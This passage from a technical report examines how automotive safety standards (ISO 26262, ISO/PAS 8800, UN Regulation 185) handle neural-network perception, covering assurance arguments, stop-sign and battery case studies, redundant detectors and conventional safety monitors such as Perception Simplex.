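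| Keeping the test environment close to the real one (9.4.6) | Fully, and it matters more than for ordinary code |

Requirement 9.4.3, under which developers must show that a unit achieves its specified function, causes trouble in practice. Salay and Czarnecki read it to mean that every failed test is serious, at every ASIL, because programmers can remove all errors on inputs they know about. A detector that misses 50 of 10,000 test pedestrians would then need 50 careful assessments, and retraining it to find those 50 might make it miss others. Their report says that the highest acceptable error rate should follow from the safety requirements and their ASIL, but it gives no rate for any level.

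Under one of its entirely new requirements, a team must justify using machine learning at all. For example, detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres needs a trained network, but programmers can specify and write code that detects obstacles within 10 metres from radar or laser readings. Detecting obstacles is enough if the car only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, but not if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person.

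Another new requirement is that engineers find out why each test passed or failed. A detector that reports a pedestrian because it has recognised a zebra crossing has passed for the wrong reason and may miss the same person elsewhere. The requirement is sensible, but a team can comply only as far as it can interpret the network.

### Starting before the software

Researchers who want to adapt the standard disagree about where the changes should begin. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) proposed treating the network as a software unit and adapting three activities: training, checking the model's sensitivity, and designing test cases. Radlak and colleagues object that starting there is too late, because other engineers have already chosen the cameras and processors by the time a project reaches Part 6, on software. If the safety argument then turns out to require two different networks running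 side by side, the car may lack a second graphics processor to run one of them.

They therefore begin in Part 3, the concept phase, and assign machine learning tasks to the work products (documents and other results) that the standard already requires. They illustrate each one with a system that keeps a car in its lane on dry motorways, in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The item definition records these limits. The hazard analysis adds the case where the network misreads the lane because the markings follow an unfamiliar pattern. The technical safety concept calls for two networks with separate cameras and a vote between them.

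The later documents in the example report problems. A safety analysis finds that the two networks will tend to make the same mistakes because they have similar designs and learned from the same images, and it recommends replacing one of them. The software requirements require two people to label each image independently, but a further analysis finds that the second set of labels is the first set shifted sideways by a constant amount. Final testing finds that the data contains no winter motorways and that the monitor cannot recognise winter, so a driver could switch the system on in conditions it was not designed for.

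Radlak and colleagues made up these findings to show what belongs in each document, so the example gives no evidence that the process would catch such problems. They acknowledge that they have not validated the approach. Doing so would mean building a data set and a network together from written requirements, then testing the result on the road. They also leave out performance targets and pass marks, and call their work a preliminary proposal for use until a dedicated standard exists.

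Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) tried to provide part of what was missing by linking test methods to ASILs. They add three phases to the life cycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. For each phase they define desired properties, including robustness, handling of uncertainty and interpretability, and recommend methods for achieving them. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) explains that each test method receives a "rigor" value for how effectively it achieves the desired property, and that more effective methods support a higher ASIL.

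This is closer to the tables that engineers know from Part 6, but it covers only ASIL A and B. It would not cover an emergency brake if missing a pedestrian is rated ASIL C, or a driverless car at ASIL D. The idea of grading comes from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. Radlak and colleagues note that IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence, so its grades cannot rest on much experience with neural networks, and the new grades depend heavily on expert judgement.

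CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company and the employer of Gracic and Pawelke, reports that Volkswagen teams already use the concept. One developer says it revealed "white spots" in the choice of training data, and another says it reduced the need for slow tests in the vehicle. Both are satisfied colleagues and give no figures, but their statements show that a development team can work with the concept.

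### The third edition

*Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) argues that ISO needs to update the standard itself. A revision is under way. In March 2026, ISO (2026) closed comments on a second working draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and qualifying software tools. By 14 October, ISO had advanced Part 8 to a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote on the text, and had opened a 12-week ballot. The ballot on Part 10, the guidelines, opened the same day, and both run until early January 2027.

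Part 6 matters most for networks, but its public status is less clear. DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-6* (2024), an entry in the German standards body's register, lists the document as a working draft and the project's start as October 2024. ISO published the parts of the second edition together, so Part 6 may well be nearly as far along as the others. The 2018 text, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024 (ISO, 2018), remains in force until the new edition appears.

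UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration, include guidelines on training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800. If the final text does all this, ISO will have adopted much of what the Waterloo researchers proposed. But UL, a testing and certification company, wrote in January 2024, when preparation had just begun, and committees often drop or move material. Ward was already asking then how to keep ISO 26262 aligned with separate documents in such a fast-changing field. ISO has since put its own gap analysis in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, which may reduce the need for a long treatment in Part 6.

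The scope statements in the October drafts still exclude the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems. If Part 6 does the same, even a thoroughly adapted edition will cover only faults such as a corrupted weight or a faulty training program. A detector that works as built but misses a man in a dark coat will be left to ISO 21448.

### Effort as evidence of safety

A table of techniques shows how much work a team has done, but a team could complete every row and still produce a detector that misses too many people. Radlak and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Waterloo analyses, which do not assess how well the techniques deal with the new kinds of failure that machine learning introduces.

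Defenders can reply that an adapted table should not be rejected for failing to prove low risk, because the original tables have never proved it for ordinary software either. Part 6 relies on rigour in development instead of measured error rates, an approach that Salay and Czarnecki call the "safety assurance principle". Regulators and carmakers accept that rigour as sufficient. Nobody asks the programmers of an anti-lock brake to state how many dangerous bugs per million lines are left, or to show how many crashes a code review prevented.

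The reply is right about consistency, but it does not show that the principle carries over to networks. Engineers can review ordinary code against a specification, and they have long experience of cars whose software they developed in this way. If the techniques were poor, recalls and accidents would have given them some chance to notice. The adapted techniques have no such record, and by the Waterloo score at most about a quarter of the recommended verification methods, by weight, still work on a component that is both unspecified and unreadable. Researchers could test whether the replacements are effective by building networks with and without a given technique and comparing how often they fail in realistic driving. Neither the Waterloo reports nor the paper by Radlak and colleagues includes such a comparison.

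Unlike most programmers, teams that train networks have a measured failure rate. An adapted Part 6 could require both the techniques and a maximum miss rate for each ASIL, so an assessor could reject a carefully developed detector that still performed badly. ISO would first have to set those rates and determine how errors per image translate into danger on the road.

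## A separate AI standard with an argument for each project

ISO declined to set such rates in ISO/PAS 8800, its first specification on AI in cars. ISO writes in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has many uses in vehicles and the state of the art changes quickly. The specification instead sets out a life cycle and leaves each project to build an assurance argument (ISO's term for a safety case) for its own AI system.

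### Why one table would not suit every project

ISO applies the specification to AI in any series-production road vehicle except mopeds. This includes networks that estimate a battery's remaining charge and networks that detect pedestrians, and a pass mark set for one is not useful for the other.

Even for a single task, the acceptable error rate depends on the rest of the car. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a network that finds stop signs. One requirement in the example appears to allow a false detection in up to 1 percent of camera frames. At ten frames a second, that is one false stop sign every ten seconds. A car that braked on a single frame would be undrivable at that rate, but a car that waits until several frames show a sign might hardly ever react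 to a false one. If ISO set the limit at 1 percent, it would be far too lax for the first car, while a limit strict enough for the first car would force the maker of the second to achieve more accuracy than it needs.

Standards committees also work more slowly than AI researchers. Work on the third edition of ISO 26262, for example, has taken years. A table of recommended training and test methods could be out of date the day it is published, and engineers would then spend their time justifying departures from it.

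The approach builds on ISO 26262, which already lets developers replace a listed technique if they give a rationale and requires them to produce a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this exception to most of the work on the network. It also addresses the complaint that a team could complete every row of a table and still produce a poor detector, because the team now has to explain why its evidence supports the claim that the detector is safe enough.

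### How the work divides between the standards

Engineers still analyze hazards at the vehicle level, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For example, they rate a failure to detect a pedestrian for severity, exposure and controllability. ISO/PAS 8800 applies once they have assigned a safety requirement to an AI system.

Engineers then choose methods according to the cause of the harm. For malfunctions, such as a processor fault that corrupts one of the detector's weights, they use ISO 26262, adapted where necessary. For functional insufficiencies, they use an extended form of the methods in ISO 21448.

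Some AI falls outside ISO 21448 because that standard concerns functions that need to be aware of the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The system in the battery study *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* likewise needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because it has no complex sensors.

Some AI is simple enough to need only ISO 26262. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI in safety functions across all industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs further methods, which engineers can identify, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for Class III. A pedestrian detector cannot be in Class I because so much of ISO 26262 Part 6 does not apply to it. ISO/PAS 8800 uses general ideas from TR 5469, such as patterns for redundancy, but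 not its classes. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance.

A further ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025), covers the design, verification and validation of the whole driving system in self-driving cars. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI in that system. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) listed the automotive guidance on AI at the time as annexes to ISO 21448 and to the draft of ISO/TS 5083, plus the planned ISO/PAS 8800. The published ISO/PAS 8800 reconciles the material in those annexes and adds to it.

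### From root causes to requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 contains a causal model to help engineers find functional insufficiencies. The model is a chain that connects an AI error to its root cause. For the pedestrian detector, the chain might start with a data set that contains few people in dark clothing. The network trained on it has a weakness that stays hidden until low sun causes the network to miss the man in the dark coat. The error becomes dangerous if nothing else in the car, such as a radar, compensates for it. Engineers can intervene at any link by collecting more images, changing the training, switching the function off in low sun or adding the radar.

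They then derive requirements for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs to this step, including the vehicle-level safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system may receive, and insufficiencies found after the car is on the road. Because this last input feeds back into the requirements, the life cycle is a loop, although it keeps the shape of the V-model.

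According to Hawkins, engineers must trace each refined requirement either to something the vehicle needs or to a possible cause of error. They must also report back if the AI system fails to meet a requirement or meets it for only some inputs. If the detector works poorly in dense fog, for example, the vehicle engineers can then restrict the function to clearer weather.

The stop sign example shows how one safety requirement changes form on its way down to the data:

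| Level | Requirement in the stop sign example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI system | Detect stop signs in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres; place them within 1.2 metres of their true position; limit false detections |
| Trained model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in the listed kinds of rain, fog, glare and damage |
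| Data | Images that match the car's camera, British road signs only, complete boxes, equal numbers of each sign, every viable combination of conditions |

Each step down involves a judgement that an assessor would need to check. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres to a sign in just under six seconds, so at ten frames a second it records about 58 frames of each sign. A detector that misses two frames of every sign meets the 95 percent requirement and is probably harmless. Unless the team applies the percentage to each sign separately, a detector also meets the requirement if it detects 95 out of 100 signs in every frame and misses the other five completely, and only the target per 1,000 miles distinguishes these two cases.

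The step to mean average precision is even harder. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes fit. Intersection over union measures fit by dividing the area that the network's box and the hand-drawn box share by the area they cover together. If the network's box lies inside the correct one and is 10 percent too small in both width and height, the score for fit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at any distance. But if the car judges distance from the size of the box, it places a sign 10 metres away about 1.1 metres too far off, which is just acceptable, and a sign 80 metres away about 9 metres too far off. Hawkins therefore requires the team to justify the 0.90 by calculating real distances from the video images.

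### Design, data, testing and operation

In the design phase, the team has to justify its choice of AI technology and argue that its measures against errors work. It must also look for differences between the computers it trains the network on and the processor in the car. Engineers often compress a network to fit a smaller chip, which can change its output.

The data has its own life cycle, with requirements, a safety analysis, verification and maintenance. In the example, the car will drive in Britain, but the initial data is about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken on German roads. The team removes signs that British roads do not have, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and argues that the camera used in Germany is comparable to the one on the car.

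The requirement to cover every viable combination of conditions is very demanding. Hawkins's simplified list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 signs would take about 74,000 images, more than the entire collection. Some combinations cannot occur, but the collection would still have gaps. In the example, the team finds too few images with heavy rain. It fills the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

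For verification, people who did not develop the network assemble a separate set of images. They add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. To derive test cases, they can use methods from Part 6 that still apply to neural networks, including error guessing and tests at boundary values. In the example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, but the team still has to establish how thick a real fog that represents. Validation then checks the original safety requirements with the AI system installed in the larger system.

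Alongside this work, engineers carry out a safety analysis that draws on test results as well as the design, so they can look for a common cause behind a cluster of failures. An annex illustrates one suitable technique, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), in which engineers look for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late, and work back to their possible causes, which need not include a broken part.

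ISO/PAS 8800 covers the period after sale in more detail than most of the methods in the early surveys. Under the standard, manufacturers collect data from cars in use, assess any new risk and re-evaluate the assurance argument at intervals. If they retrain the network, they validate and approve it again before sending it to the cars. Engineers still have to decide how much of the old evidence they can keep.

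The last step is to establish grounds for trusting the tools, because a fault in the training software could damage every network that a company produces. ISO gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI, such as the generative model that adds rain to the stop sign images. Hawkins relies on people checking a random sample of that model's output.

Much of this resembles AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance that Hawkins and others at York published in 2021. Its six stages run from defining the network's role to deploying it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes how the results of each AMLAS activity fill in part of a template for the safety argument. AMLAS is free and more specific than ISO/PAS 8800 about how to write the argument. But *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025)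 notes that AMLAS concentrates on development, so a carmaker would need other guidance for cars already on the road.

### What the annexes leave open

BSI listed addressing gaps in ISO 26262 as one purpose of the project that became ISO/PAS 8800. Annex C covers those gaps most fully, going through the older standard and noting where machine learning needs something different. In the August 2024 draft, the annex covered Part 4 of ISO 26262, on the system, and Part 6, on software. A team can use Annex C, like the Waterloo analyses, to decide which familiar techniques to keep.

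Annex G catalogues measures for building and training the network. The draft's headings include redundant designs, handling unfamiliar inputs, training for robustness, calibrating confidence, and maps that show which parts of an image influenced the output. Annex H lists typical performance metrics for machine learning. Annex B gives a sample argument, and Annex F covers finding software units inside a network.

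All the annexes are informative, so a team can conform to the specification without following them. The binding requirements use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate". For example, a team must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors and give every test case pass/fail criteria, but the team decides which measures are sufficient and what counts as a pass. Two teams with the same pedestrian detector at ASIL D could therefore still choose different methods, one a mathematical proof and the other a simulation campaign. Each would now have to write down why its choice is enough, which neither had to do in the same form when the surveys appeared.

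ISO's reason for stopping there is only partly convincing. The range of uses explains why one threshold cannot cover both batteries and pedestrians, but not why ISO could not set minimum test methods for a common task, such as detecting pedestrians from a forward-facing camera, and update them every few years.

### Whether a weak argument can pass

The team that wants approval for its product also chooses the measures, the thresholds and the evidence. If its model scores 0.91, the team can set the threshold at 0.90, write the justification afterwards and still have a file that looks complete.

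In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those responsible for it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. Anyone who has to argue that a car is safe when their employer is about to launch it faces the same temptation to assume that it is.

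Supporters of assurance arguments reply that somebody independent has to examine them. ISO 26262 already requires an assessment for functions with a high ASIL, and at ASIL D the assessor must come from a different department or organisation. An assessor could ask when the team set its threshold, and could notice that a requirement of 95 percent of frames would still be met if five signs in a hundred were never detected. The sample argument in Annex B helps by including "assurance claim points", where the team must give separate reasons for trusting an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. In the stop sign example, the claim that the two cameras are comparable would be an obvious place for one.

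Like ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, leaves technology and pass marks to the developer. But it also requires independent assessment and contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address and of common mistakes in arguing about them. A team can still argue badly about a listed topic, but it must give a reason for leaving one out. This makes UL 4600 a useful supplement to ISO/PAS 8800, especially for driverless cars, for which it was mainly written.

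Independence does not guarantee a good assessment. The Nimrod review also criticised the company that had acted as independent adviser. Assessors paid by the manufacturer may want to be hired again, and few people know both functional safety and machine learning well.

On 22 October 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first certificate for the development of automatic emergency braking to Mobileye, a supplier of camera systems. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that an independent audit confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448. This is useful evidence that Mobileye searches for triggering conditions in an orderly way. However, the finding concerns the process and ISO 21448, so it does not establish an acceptable miss rate for the detector or conformity with ISO/PAS 8800.

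### Regulators adopt the safety case

For driverless cars, public authorities will now read these arguments too. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

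Under the global technical regulation, a manufacturer must document a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the safety case needs support from a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles are in use. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that the manufacturer's processes must be audited and that the vehicles must store data on automated driving.

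The UN forum made the same choice as ISO. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the draft rules relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The UN safety case covers the whole driving system, so it is broader than the argument in ISO/PAS 8800, which a manufacturer could use as the part that deals with AI. Approval authorities have powers that a hired assessor lacks, such as refusing approval, and monitoring may reveal a weak case after launch. The rules cover only automated driving systems, so they do not apply to the emergency brake in a car with a driver.

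Authorities, like private assessors, have difficulty deciding whether a number is good enough. They can find a missing step or a contradiction in the argument, but to reject a well-documented miss rate as too high, they need something to compare it with, such as results from similar systems or an agreed method of deriving the limit.

### From a specification to a series of standards

ISO has started work that could provide some of this. On 10 February 2026, it marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, 14 months after publishing it. ISO dropped its initial plan for a two-part specification. On 7 October, it registered the first two parts of a new series, ISO 8800, as full International Standards, which need broader agreement than a publicly available specification (PAS).

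ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to contain the life cycle and general requirements for any AI technology and any use. ISO intends later parts to add application examples and more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. These later parts would supply some of the detail that ISO left out in 2024, which is more feasible in a document about one kind of AI. Parts 1 and 2 were only registered projects in October, and standards usually take about three years from that stage.

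Two smaller projects began on 2 June 2026 in the ISO working group on AI safety in vehicles. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) is the register entry for TR 25026, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) is the entry for TR 25016. TR 25026 could help a team choose measures suited to a pedestrian detector, and TR 25016 could show how others have set thresholds. In June, DIN listed both as approved work items, the stage before a first draft. Both will be technical reports, which inform but set no requirements. Assessors could still use them as a reference point, so a team that ignored a published method would have to expect questions.

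There is also pressure for firm numbers. In September 2026, China's standards authority approved a project for an international standard on AI safety in cars, which Chinese and American experts will lead together. 王 (2026) covered the project for a state broadcaster in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the main goal was to establish quantitative indicators, along with risk controls from analysis to operation. Li gave a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

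This rate is 100,000 times higher than the one dangerous failure in a billion hours that the strictest industrial and aviation standards allow, so the two figures probably measure different things. At Li's rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, could have one incident every day. That might be tolerable if an incident means a car has to pull over safely, but not if it means a car hits someone.

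## Keeping the safety requirement on a conventional monitor

Nobody would have to agree on how often a network may fail if another part of the car stopped all of its dangerous outputs in time. Engineers have long paired components that are too complex to verify with simpler ones that override their unsafe outputs. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the idea for control systems under the name Simplex. Similar designs are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). Automotive engineers call the simpler component a safety monitor or safety cage.

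### How the requirement moves to the monitor

In the usual pattern, both components receive the same input signals. The complex one, which engineers call the actuator even if it doesn't move anything, computes an output. The monitor checks whether this output is within a safe range and blocks it if it isn't.

ISO 26262 has a procedure for dividing the responsibility, called ASIL decomposition. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that if two elements can each meet a safety requirement alone and are "sufficiently independent", they may carry lower ASILs than the original requirement. Engineers can split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management). Borg and colleagues describe a proposal to develop the complex function under QM and only the safety cage to a higher ASIL.

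Keeping the safety requirement on a conventional monitor would remove most of the difficulties of applying ISO 26262 to a neural network, and ISO could leave the standard almost as it is. Engineers could specify the monitor completely, review its code and test it with the techniques in Part 6. Retraining the network would leave the monitor unchanged, so an assessor could still use the existing evidence for it. The network would still have to work well, because constant overrides from the monitor would make the car unpleasant to drive, but its miss rate would be a matter of quality rather than safety.

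This works only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. If it can't, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, some of the safety requirements stay with the network, and the team has to prove that the network meets them. The monitor also needs a safe action to take. A tacit assumption in ISO 26262 is that a car is safe once a faulty function switches off. That assumption is reasonable for an emergency brake in a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless car has to keep steering.

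### A battery has limits that sensors can measure

The same battery study, by researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, is a favourable example of this pattern. If the network's estimate of the remaining charge is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery. Overcharging can overheat the cells and cause thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself uncontrollably. The most severe hazard in the study is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

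The monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate in time to prevent thermal runaway. Ordinary sensors measure both quantities, and battery engineers can specify limits for them, so the monitor doesn't have to work out the true state of charge.

The researchers use the monitor as the boundary between the two standards. ISO 26262 covers the monitor and any ordinary code that prepares the network's inputs, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model. But the monitor handles only some of the failures, so the network keeps some safety requirements. The researchers left the other failures to the AI side, including estimates that freeze at a plausible value or swing up and down.

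The researchers tested how the network responds to faulty inputs by corrupting the data fed to a trained model that another team had published. The model receives each voltage, current and temperature reading as a 64-bit number. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge, then compared the model's estimates with those from clean data. They covered bits 3 to 64, leaving out the first two because fixing those could produce numbers large enough to cause program errors.

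Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the corruption did not reliably predict the size of the error. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most but affected the estimates least, perhaps because the model gives temperature little weight. Some faults had no effect for part of the discharge. The program scales all readings to between 0 and 1, and bit 11 is already 1 in any reading from 0.5 up to 1. Fixing it at 1 leaves a reading of 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. In the voltage data, this fault caused significant errors only once the charge had fallen below about 44 percent.

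These results are a good reason to have a monitor, but they don't show that this one works, because the researchers left testing it for later. They also measured only the size of each error, not its direction, although the hazard comes from estimates that are too low. Their data covered discharging, whereas overcharging happens while the battery charges. A fault in the network's copy of the voltage reading would not affect the monitor, but a faulty voltage sensor could give both a wrong reading, leaving only the temperature limit to stop the charging.

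### A monitor for pedestrians needs its own perception

A thermometer can show that a battery is too hot, but no comparable instrument shows that a person is standing in the road. A monitor for the pedestrian detector has to interpret camera, radar or lidar (laser) data, and engineers used a neural network for the detector because that data is hard to interpret.

Designers can give the monitor an easier task, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor built on this principle. The paper reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the automated system failed to detect something in its path or ignored it. In one crash, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored them.

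The monitor built by Bansal and colleagues finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar points. A lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. On a flat road, each beam hits the ground a little further away than the one below it, so a line between neighbouring points is nearly level. When a beam hits something upright, the line turns steeply upwards. The monitor treats a change of more than 10 degrees in the line's angle as the start of an obstacle. Since engineers know the beam angles and the sensor's height, they could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the monitor to find it at a given distance.

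From this they derived the highest speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle that the network has missed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here *a* is the car's deceleration, *L* is the longest computing delay and *D* is the distance available for stopping. In the simulation, the car braked at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was as tall as the back of a saloon car. The limit came to 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h), a speed from which the car needs about 21 metres to stop.

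They also tested the method on real lidar data that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded in clear weather. Of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the method split into two objects, so they counted no misses. In simulations where they hid the obstacle from the driving software's detector, the outcomes below the speed limit matched those of a car that braked from the start.

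This guarantee is much stronger evidence than a miss rate, but it covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it excludes a child running out between parked vans. It also depends on visibility. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold. For a lidar that reaches 100 metres in clear air, their formula gives a maximum speed of about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

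Such a monitor can also brake when it should not, and preventing unintended braking is a safety goal too. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger to the car. With the original monitor, the car finished its route in one run out of ten. When they let the monitor use the lane boundaries that the driving network had detected, so that it responded more gently to obstacles outside the car's lane, the car finished seven.

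They prove that the monitor may safely use a network's output for this purpose if neither that output nor the obstacle detector feeds into the other. The proof covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. In their experiment, both came from the same end-to-end network and sensors, so a single problem such as glare could disrupt both, and the proof would then no longer apply.

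Other monitors rely on the network even more. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks the final throttle, brake and steering commands against five traffic rules and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It gets most of its information about the scene from the network it is checking, but it also uses radar to brake for solid objects of any kind. In simulation it reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 percent without retraining the network, so almost half of them remained even in the best case.

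### Misses that two detectors share

A team could instead use a second neural network to catch the first one's misses, but this helps much less if even a small share of their misses coincide. Two detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 would both miss 1 in 10,000 if they failed independently. If a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, for example because low sun affects both, they would both miss about 1 in 1,000.

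Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two detectors with the same small miss rate *p*:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0011. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and simple pictures, and measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but changing the architecture made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss 1 person in 100 would both miss about 1 in 160.

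These networks were much simpler than a car's detector. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven full-size detectors on images from a driving simulator and compared all 21 possible pairs. They counted missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector from the YOLO family was wrong in about 19 percent of cases and shared errors with another YOLO model in about 16 percent, so the second model added little. The best pair, which combined two very different designs, shared errors in about 7 percent of cases. Two independent detectors with 19 percent error rates would share errors in fewer than 4 percent. Architecture mattered more here than in the earlier experiment, probably because the designs differed by far more than one extra layer.

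Different types of sensor may help further. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that in bad weather a camera may miss objects, whereas a lidar may report objects that are not there because its beams reflect off particles in the air. The benefit is smaller if the car merges all its sensor data into one picture before looking for objects. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes such a design as redundant but not independent, because mud on the camera can spoil the whole picture. Software faults such as frozen or delayed frames can also corrupt the data before the car merges it, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

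Establishing that two detectors are independent also takes a lot of testing. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that the pair misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent test cases without a joint miss. Testing each detector separately for a miss rate of 1 in 100 takes only a few hundred cases, but the team can multiply the two rates only if the correlation is very low, around 0.01 or less. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating such a low correlation takes roughly as many cases as the direct test.

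### Monitors generated from formal rules

Some monitors do without a second detector and check whether the first one's output makes sense over time. In FAME, the framework in *Taming Silent Failures*, engineers write a rule in signal temporal logic, a mathematical notation for how quantities may change over time, and a program turns it into code for the monitor. In the published test, the rule required the detector's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames for any object it had classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. The monitor therefore uses the network's own confidence, and how far a car can rely on that is a separate question.

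The developers, at National Taiwan University, ran a pedestrian detector through 200 simulated scenarios. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary ones. The other 100 included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of them without showing any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 79 and 99 percent. The monitor could raise false alarms in as many as 3.6 percent of ordinary runs.

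In one scenario, glare caused the detector to lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor reacted because the detector had already been tracking the person. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The developers propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it records what every object is, but a car on the road has no such record. The original rule also does not cover a person the detector never finds, because it applies only to objects already classified as pedestrians.

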